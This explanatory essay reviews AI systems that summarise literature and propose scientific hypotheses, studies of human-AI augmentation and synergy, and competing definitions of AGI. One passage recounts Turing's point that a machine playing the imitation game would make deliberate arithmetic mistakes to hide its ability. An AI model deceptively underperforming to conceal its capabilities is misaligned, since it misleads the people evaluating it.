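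Length does not explain OpenScholar's result, though its answers were much longer than the human experts'. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the experts. Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length on 50 questions by having GPT-4o shorten the answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to about 333 words. Expert judges preferred the short answers to the human ones or called a tie 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the full-length answers. But the judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to check many citations. Some also said that the system cited dated or minor papers where a specialist would have chosen the standard ones.

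A second comparison, reported in Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), found that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1 percent on correctness and that GPT-4o invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations. GPT-4o is now badly outdated, and the researchers ran it without any way to look up papers. The result therefore shows how important retrieval is, but not whether OpenScholar is better than current models that can search. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes later tools from OpenScholar's builders that search in several rounds and write longer reports.

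These tests required reviews of existing research, so they measure how well the system finds and summarises it. They are little evidence of whether the system could have done what Swanson did.

### Systems that propose hypotheses

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and the nonprofit FutureHouse's Robin, two systems that try to go further. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Co-Scientist as a group of agents that generate hypotheses, debate and rank them, and refine the best. Among other things, it proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Some showed potential benefit in experiments on cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. According to Nature Asia, the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

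Robin combines AI agents that search the literature with one that analyses laboratory data. Its builders applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that can destroy central vision, and it proposed ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block certain enzymes, as a treatment. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system planned experiments in human cells, drew conclusions from the data and proposed follow-up work.

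People still did a good deal of the work. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) explains that Google calls its approach "scientist in the loop", meaning that researchers regularly use their own judgement to steer the system. Robin's abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), describes its approach as "semi-autonomous". Robin generated the hypotheses and analysed the data, but people carried out the laboratory work.

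How far these inferences went beyond the literature is also debatable. Ars Technica describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the type "this drug will work for that". Robin's builders believe that nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for this disease before. But they said in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a move no expert had expected from the program AlphaGo in a 2016 Go match. When people online called the idea obvious in retrospect, one of the builders, Andrew White, took it as a sign that they believed it. People could also call Swanson's hypothesis obvious in retrospect, and an obvious idea that nobody has tried can still help patients. Both systems ran on models that are now old, including Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist, so their results are a poor guide to the limits of current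 models.

A third system, Kosmos, gives a better idea of where such reasoning goes wrong. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues built it at Edison Scientific, whose staff include several of Robin's builders, and describe it in *Kosmos* (2025). A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. It then works for up to 12 hours, on average reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. It keeps its findings in a shared record and uses them to plan its next tasks. At the end it writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis.

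Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports and judged 79.4 percent of them accurate. The rate differed by type:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Kosmos was thus much less reliable at interpreting its findings than at reporting them. Because the sample had only nineteen statements, the true accuracy rate for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Still, a gap like this would be expected if inference is harder than summary. The gap matters in practice because a scientist would want the syntheses most, and can't tell from the citations which ones are wrong.

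In one run, Kosmos analysed data from an unpublished study of mice whose brains had been cool enough to resist injury. Like the human researchers, it found that the cold brains seemed to be recycling nucleotides, the small molecules that cells use to build DNA and carry energy. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched theirs. But it went further than they had and concluded that the cells were not making more nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they gave the amount of each substance at one moment and not the rate at which cells were making it. That amount also depends on how fast cells use the substance up.

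### Checking predictions against later papers

Checking hypotheses one by one is slow, so some researchers use a shortcut called backtesting. They give a system only the papers available up to a certain date, then see whether later papers support its predictions.

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Theorizer, a system that writes theories about AI research. For each topic, Theorizer gathers up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results and proposes general laws, each with its evidence and the conditions under which it should hold. Stating conditions is one way to reconcile sources. For example, the claims that fish oil delays Raynaud's attacks and that it does nothing no longer conflict if the first is limited to primary Raynaud's.

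Theorizer used papers up to June 2025. A language model then derived predictions from each law and searched papers from the following six months for tests of them. A prediction's score was the number of papers supporting it divided by the number supporting or contradicting it. For comparison, the researchers had Theorizer's underlying model write theories from memory. They also asked for some theories likely to be accurate and others likely to be new.

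| Aim | Source of the theories | Score for tested predictions | Laws that any later paper tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% |

Reading the literature made little difference to the safe theories, presumably because the model already had enough information to produce them, but it helped much more with the new ones. However, later papers tested only a small and possibly unrepresentative share of the new theories, and the model was overconfident about them. It estimated that 76 percent of the predictions in its literature-based novel theories would hold. Counting papers is also a crude way to settle a disagreement, because five weak studies count for more than one good one, and Jansen and colleagues note that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

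Hakken, from Sony AI, is closer to Swanson's method. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) assembled about 7.1 million three-part statements from biomedical papers, each naming two things and the relation between them, such as a drug that prevents a disease. For two things that no paper has connected, Hakken predicts which of 23 kinds of relation might hold, based on how findings about each have built up over the years and on sentences that mention one without the other. Predicting the kind of relation addresses the main weakness of co-occurrence, which doesn't show what kind of link to look for.

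In backtests with cut-off dates of 1990, 2000 and 2010, Hakken predicted many of the relations that appeared over the following decade, and did only moderately worse for the later years. These results call for caution because Hakken includes a language model released in 2024, which may have learned from papers published after the cut-off. Besold and colleagues consider such leakage very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Theorizer's test is less exposed to this problem because its model's training data ended before the test papers appeared.

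The team also went to the laboratory. Hakken produced about 1.5 million hypotheses about genes involved in ageing. After a further round of filtering, biologists chose three that they found interesting, and an independent laboratory tested them:

- TP53, the gene most often mutated in human cancers, affects the activity of the gene BAMBI. The experiments supported this.
- RAF1, an enzyme, lowers the activity of TNF, a gene involved in inflammation. TNF activity rose when the laboratory applied a drug meant to block RAF1, and the team counted the prediction as confirmed. But there were signs that the drug had activated RAF1 instead, so it is unclear whether RAF1 lowers TNF activity or raises it.
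- SOAT1 affects the activity of the gene STAT3. The experiments showed no effect.

Experts picked the three hypotheses by hand, so two successes out of three cannot show how many of the other 1.5 million are true. The TP53 result is also not very specific, because "affects" could mean that TP53 either reduces or increases BAMBI's activity. If TP53 reduces it, losing TP53 could help a tumour grow, while if TP53 increases it, the gene may be preventing scarring or the spread of cancer.

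A fairly narrow program can make inferences from the literature without being good at summarizing it. Hakken predicts relations that no paper states, but it works only with concepts and the links between them, so it could not write the kind of review that OpenScholar produces. This casts doubt on the idea that a machine must master each operation before attempting the next.

### Why a plausible inference still needs an experiment

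Swanson's two premises were that people with Raynaud's have thick blood and that fish oil thins it. Both could be true without fish oil helping, because thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, or the thinning might be too slight to matter. If an argument depends on four premises, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all four will be true only about 41 percent of the time. The benefit appeared in primary Raynaud's but not in secondary, which nobody could have worked out from the titles.

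Searching on a large scale makes this worse. Suppose a system generates 100,000 hypotheses and one in a thousand is true. A good reviewer, either an expert or another program, judges 90 percent of the true ones plausible and only 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 90 true hypotheses and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the plausible hypotheses are right. A better reviewer would raise that percentage, but reviewers usually work from the same papers as the system and tend to repeat the mistakes in them.

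An experiment adds information that the papers do not contain. A test on cells provides only part of that information, because a drug that works in a dish may never reach the right tissue in a patient, or may do harm elsewhere in the body. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof establishes its conclusion without an experiment, and a computer can check the proof, which has helped AI systems solve famous open problems.

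Some machines can also run the experiments. King, who has also proposed levels of autonomy for such systems, helped build Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam expressed competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam could do this partly because its subject was small enough to express in logic. Co-Scientist and Robin can draw on the literature of many diseases, but they depend on people to run the experiments that test their hypotheses.

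## When does a machine strengthen a person's thinking, and when does it replace it?

With Robin and Co-Scientist, people do the laboratory work because the software cannot. Other researchers wanted people and machines to share work so that the person would think better. Whether the person does think better depends on which part of the work the machine does. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet to try out twenty budgets still has to choose one. If a program chooses the budget and the accountant signs it, the budget may be better, but the accountant's judgement has not contributed to it.

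### Three early plans

The idea of amplifying intelligence came from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied how machines and living things regulate themselves. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared mental power with muscle power. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the steam engine eventually multiplied physical power. A worker in the 1950s might control a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. Intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200, so Ashby saw little point in waiting for a genius.

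Ashby treated intelligence as the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy, because any random process will do it eventually. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce cos²x + sin²x = 1, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce cos²x + sin²x = 2, which a mathematician can reject as false.

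The amplifier selects in two stages, with a small selection setting off a much larger one. Suppose someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green, and a secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory. The caller's choice between two plumbers amounts to one bit of selection, and the secretary's amounts to 15.6 bits, because it takes between 15 and 16 halvings to get from 50,000 numbers down to one. Ashby's Homeostat, a machine with four boxes of circuits that disturbed one another, worked on this principle. It tried settings from a random list of about 300,000 combinations until four needles came to rest at the centre, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would do that.

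Ashby hoped to apply the method to the economy. People would set conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and the machine would search for a way of organising society that met them. It would give people an answer they could not have found themselves and might not understand. Although Ashby called the machine an amplifier, it would do nearly all the thinking and leave people to define a good result.

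Licklider wanted computers to take over the preparation for thinking. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, because each measured the noise differently. Once the results were comparable, he needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they involved. He acknowledged that a record of one person's work proves little, but he hoped that a fast enough computer would let him spend those hours on the part that needed insight and explore problems he did not yet know how to state.

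Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it before then, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

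Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined the aim of augmentation as helping a person understand and solve complex problems faster or better, including problems they could not have solved before. In his 1962 framework, he had already shifted the focus from the machine to improving a whole system made up of a person, the artifacts they use, the language they think in, their methods, and their training. A bookkeeper, for example, uses a ledger, the terms "debit" and "credit", and the method of entering everything twice, and none of these is much use without the others.

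To show how far a tool can shape thought, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it had to be larger when he hurried. People who had only such pencils would have kept fewer records and attempted fewer long calculations, so their governments and science would have developed differently. He also imagined a better writing tool, a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any line of an earlier draft. Writers could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so the machine would change how they composed as well as how fast they typed.

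Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not expect to make anyone more intelligent. He accepted it once he decided that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system. His framework implies that a powerful new tool may disappoint if people keep their old methods and get no training.

### Better than the person, or better than both

A person and a machine can work well together in two senses. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than without it, while human-AI synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of 100 tumours, a program finds 90, and the doctor using the program finds 85. The program has augmented the doctor, but there is no synergy, because the program alone finds five more tumours than the two together.

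*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive g means the combination did better.

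| Combination compared with | Experiments included | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row shows substantial augmentation. An effect of 0.64 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74 percent of people without it. But in the average experiment, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows show that this depends heavily on which was better to begin with. People improved most on their unaided performance when the AI was better than they were (g = 0.74), but in those cases their involvement made the results worse than the AI's alone.

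One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both outcomes. Participants decided which hotel reviews were fake or identified birds in photographs. They could see the AI's answer for each review or photograph before giving their own.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A little arithmetic shows what happened. If the AI's accuracy is a, the person corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its right answers, then:

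accuracy together = a + (1 − a)c − as

With the birds, the AI got 27 of every 100 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes to reach 90 right answers. With the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. For example, they might have corrected eight of the AI's mistakes and overruled 12 of its right answers, which would take 73 right answers down to 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This experiment fits that explanation well, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks and so left the same number of mistakes to correct.

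The formula also shows why synergy gets harder as machines improve. The person improves the results only if c is more than a ÷ (1 − a) times as large as s. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, c must be more than 2.7 times as large as s. If it is right 99 percent of the time, c must be more than 99 times as large. Someone who wrongly overruled that more accurate AI on 2 percent of its right answers would make the results worse even if they caught every one of its mistakes. A person who never overrules the AI does exactly as well as the AI, which counts as augmentation if the AI is better than the person alone, but then the person is not needed.

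The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone at decisions, where people choose from fixed options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better at creating things such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 measurements and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole job and then the person picked an answer. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance, as Licklider had proposed. Those showed a small average gain, but it is also too uncertain to rely on.

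The analysis covers only experiments that also tested people alone and AI alone, so it leaves out tasks that neither could do without the other. Engelbart's definition of augmentation included such tasks. The AI systems tested were also much weaker than those of 2026. Better systems should help people more, but they also move tasks from the third row of the first table to the fourth.

### Learning when to trust the machine

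One objection to this pessimistic result is that the participants had little chance to learn; in Engelbart's terms, they were given the artifact without the training. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Participants could see when the AI disagreed with them, but had no way to find out which of them was usually right.

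Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers:

| Conditions with AI explanations | Measurements | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

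This might explain why the original analysis found that explanations made no difference on average. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. If people then learn that the answer was wrong, they may start to notice which explanations go with mistakes. When identifying birds, for example, they might learn to distrust the AI whenever it relies on the background of the photograph.

The evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues stress. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for each factor in the original analysis, one at a time, but a difference nobody recorded could still explain it. The sample of 24 measurements is also small.

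Learning may also have a limit. In three studies, Berger and colleagues could follow participants from one item to the next, and found that they learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals. Siding with the AI would remove the losses in the hotel-review task, since people who always accepted its answer would score 73 percent instead of 69. To score higher than 73 percent, they would have to know something the AI did not. This seems possible in many tasks, because earlier research has repeatedly found that a statistical formula combining separate human and AI judgements does better than either alone. People and AI make different mistakes, and the formula makes better use of the difference than people do.

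Feedback in ordinary work is often slow or ambiguous. A radiologist may not hear for months whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a manager who turns down a job applicant never learns how that person would have done.

### Scientists and programmers at work

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed working scientists about how AI had changed their research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports a sample of 637 people in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. This is roughly what Licklider had hoped for, if his record of his hours was at all typical.

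But nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble. They also reported spending a lot of time checking the AI's output and a shift towards safer questions. The figure of seven hours is the users' own estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The study comes from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and from Google and Google DeepMind, which belong to a company that sells AI.

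Licklider expected people to ask the questions and formulate the hypotheses. An OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, suggests that scientists now leave some of this work to AI. It analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When they were looking for a new direction, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and had the AI refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the AI's responses, for example by asking for a correction, and may have checked others without telling the chatbot.

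Researchers have tested programmers more rigorously. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They paid 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects that the developers had known for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

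The developers were free to ignore the AI even on tasks that allowed it, so if they had used it only where it saved time, they could hardly have been slower. They must have misjudged when it would help, and their estimates afterwards show that experience in the trial had not corrected the mistake. This is a good reason to be cautious about the scientists' seven hours. However, the trial tested early-2025 tools with developers who knew their projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used the main AI editor before. The trial did not measure the AI working alone, so it can show whether there was augmentation but not synergy.

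### Losing the comparison

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with less clear results. METR (2026) estimated that using AI reduced task time by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks to avoid possibly having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the true time saving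 is likely to be larger than estimated. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble judging how long each task took.

Measuring augmentation requires a comparison with people working without the machine, and such people are becoming harder to find. Researchers can instead compare a new AI system with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This measures how much better one assistant is than another, but not how much the people contributed, since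 a newer model that did more of the work by itself could produce the same result.

Time saved is an incomplete measure, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR therefore distinguishes the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose AI lets an analyst draw a chart in one minute instead of thirty, and the analyst now draws twenty a day instead of one. Those twenty charts would have taken ten hours without AI, but nobody would have thought them worth that much time. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

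Records from companies avoid both problems because they do not depend on opinions or volunteers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers wrote code more productively, but the firms' output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. As with the scientists, AI sped up production and left people with more to check. This is still augmentation if the checking catches real mistakes, but the person now does a different job from the one the tool was meant to help with.

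### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can outplay them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. The computers strengthened both players and apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

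In 2005 an online chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later argued that they won because of their method, since a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten strong players with machines and worse processes. Engelbart had made the same argument, and the tournament gave people results to check it against. At that time even strong programs misjudged some long-term plans, and different programs made mistakes in different positions, so a team could use disagreements between its programs to find positions that needed closer study.

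Since then the programs have become far stronger than any human player. A person with Stockfish still plays far better than the same person without it, so augmentation is larger than ever. Synergy is less likely because, by the earlier arithmetic, someone who overrules a program that is almost never wrong will usually do harm. The best remaining test is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. At the top level, nearly all games are now draws. Perhaps the people add nothing, or perhaps both sides play so close to perfectly that there is nothing left to add. Either way, human judgement can now have very little visible effect on the results.

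Other partnerships between people and machines may not go the way chess did. Chess has a fixed goal, and everyone agrees who has won. In Ashby's example of the economy, somebody had to decide that 100,000 unemployed was acceptable, and skill at searching for solutions can't settle that. Similarly, a program may be better than any doctor at choosing the treatment most likely to prolong life, but only the patient knows whether a few more months are worth the side effects. If the program asked the patient, the patient would still be contributing something the machine lacked, but the doctor might not be.

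## What would count as matching or exceeding the full human mind?

Deep Blue reached grandmaster strength at chess in 1997 but could do nothing else, so chess is no longer a plausible test of whether a machine matches the human mind. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes earlier researchers who expected more from chess programs. In 1958 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They added that there might be a trick to it, a method as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring people very close to building a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

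Later criteria cover more of what people do. The best known are conversing so that people can't tell the machine from a human, doing people's jobs, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and matching the full set of human cognitive abilities. For each criterion, it is easy to think of a machine that it would misclassify.

### Passing for a person

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with one based on a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

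The interrogator can ask about anything, from chess to poetry, so a machine that can do only one thing will soon be identified. But Turing's forecast was fairly modest. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a machine could meet the forecast even if interrogators identified it in most games.

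The game is too easy for a program that is good at seeming human. ELIZA kept people talking with a few stock replies, and Morris and colleagues point out that in practice the test often shows how easily people are fooled. The Loebner Prize competition planned a harder version for its largest award, which would require a program to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of conversation that included sound and pictures.

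Turing's imitation game is also unfair to a machine that is better than people. In one of his sample exchanges, the player waits about 30 seconds before adding 34957 to 70764 and then answers 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. A machine that could do a year's accounts in a second would have to hide this ability, so the game cannot rank anything above the human level.

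Turing accepted part of this criticism. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can still play the game well. Success in the game therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failure proves little.

### Doing people's jobs

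In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length. Nilsson argued that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs included computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and replied that humans do all of them.

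No single person does all the important jobs that humans do collectively. MIRI suggests turning the proposal into a proper test by fixing a list of important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, but concedes that this is a bit unfair because probably nobody could pass every exam. An unusually able person might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training in each job, and a machine that never slept or forgot could presumably train much faster.

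A collection of specialists could pass the employment test without being able to learn a new job. Suppose engineers build 22 separate programs and robots, one for each of Nilsson's jobs, and connect them to a single switchboard. The collection would get full marks. If it were then asked to keep bees, it could do nothing, while most of the people it replaced could learn. MIRI describes a similar "Kludge AI", assembled from the best narrow programs, and does not count it as generally intelligent because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one area to another. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI avoids this problem by requiring a machine that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human.

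The list of jobs also changes. If machines can do 60 of 100 jobs and employers stop hiring people for them, the 40 jobs left for people are all ones that machines can't do. The score would drop from 60 percent to zero even though the machines hadn't changed. Nilsson noted that many jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. He later said that being able to automate a job was enough, whether or not anyone did so, but the list of jobs would still have to be fixed.

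### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This standard is stricter than Nilsson's test, which required only acceptable work, because the machine must do better than people. It is also looser, because the machine can leave some of the work undone.

How much work a machine can leave to humans and still count as AGI depends on what "most" means. Suppose a small economy has six clerks who earn £30,000 each and four surgeons who earn £100,000 each. A machine that outperforms the clerks but cannot perform surgery can do 60 percent of the jobs but only 31 percent of the work by value, so it counts as AGI only if "most" refers to jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked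 by researchers, makes the same criticism of the wording.

Unpaid work is a harder case. A nanny who comforts a crying child is doing economically valuable work, but a father who comforts his own daughter may not be, though he needs the same understanding of the child. Morris and colleagues mention emotional intelligence and artistic creativity as parts of intelligence that a measure of economic value might miss, although some of the value of these abilities reaches the market through books, films and good managers.

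The definition also seems to imply that someone has put the machine to work. If a program diagnosed illness better than any doctor but the law did not let it practise, it would create little economic value. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that a definition should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone uses it. Use can lag behind capability by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, only by 2116. Many forecasters now expect AGI much earlier than either date.

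### Is physical skill included?

Nilsson's standard clearly included physical ability, since a dishwasher has to handle plates. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues went further with the "coffee test", in which a robot has to enter an average American house it has never seen, find the coffee machine and the coffee, and make a cup. They took the idea from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot.

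Turing deliberately left the body out of his test. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh to make it more human, and he did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. OpenAI's charter leaves unclear whether its definition of general intelligence includes physical work. Morris and colleagues take the closure of the company's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not, but the closure is weak evidence about a definition written three years earlier.

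Most recent definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. This is reasonable if the standard is the human mind, because someone who is paralysed from the neck down still has one. However, a machine could then qualify as AGI and be unable to clear a table. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, though they allow that a machine may need a body to learn some of what it needs to know about the world.

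### Matching every ability

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This description doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, tries to specify both.

One proposal divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer commands), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and holding back impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Researchers would give the machine and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of people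 the machine outperforms in each faculty.

The result is a profile with ten entries. A machine that scores below the median person on even one faculty has a significant weakness. This rules out a chess program and should also rule out the switchboard of specialists, because learning is one of the faculties.

Few people would pass either. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure is higher, but it is still bound to be well below half. A machine at the median on every faculty would therefore be more evenly capable than most of the people it is compared with.

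The approach is least reliable for a mind built very differently from a human one. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that human tests rely on test-takers sharing the basic features of human intelligence. In one common memory test, people repeat back a string of digits. Most manage about seven, and someone who manages ten probably has a good memory for other things too. A computer can repeat a million digits and still have no record of what its user told it yesterday. Burnell and colleagues try to reduce this risk by testing each faculty with several kinds of task, but nobody yet knows which human tests predict a machine's wider abilities.

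### Whose mind is the yardstick?

Suppose 30 out of 1,000 adults can write computer programs, and a machine writes worse programs than any of them. The machine ranks last among programmers but at the 97th percentile of adults, because the other 970 cannot program at all. The choice of comparison group can therefore affect its ranking more than a large improvement in the machine would.

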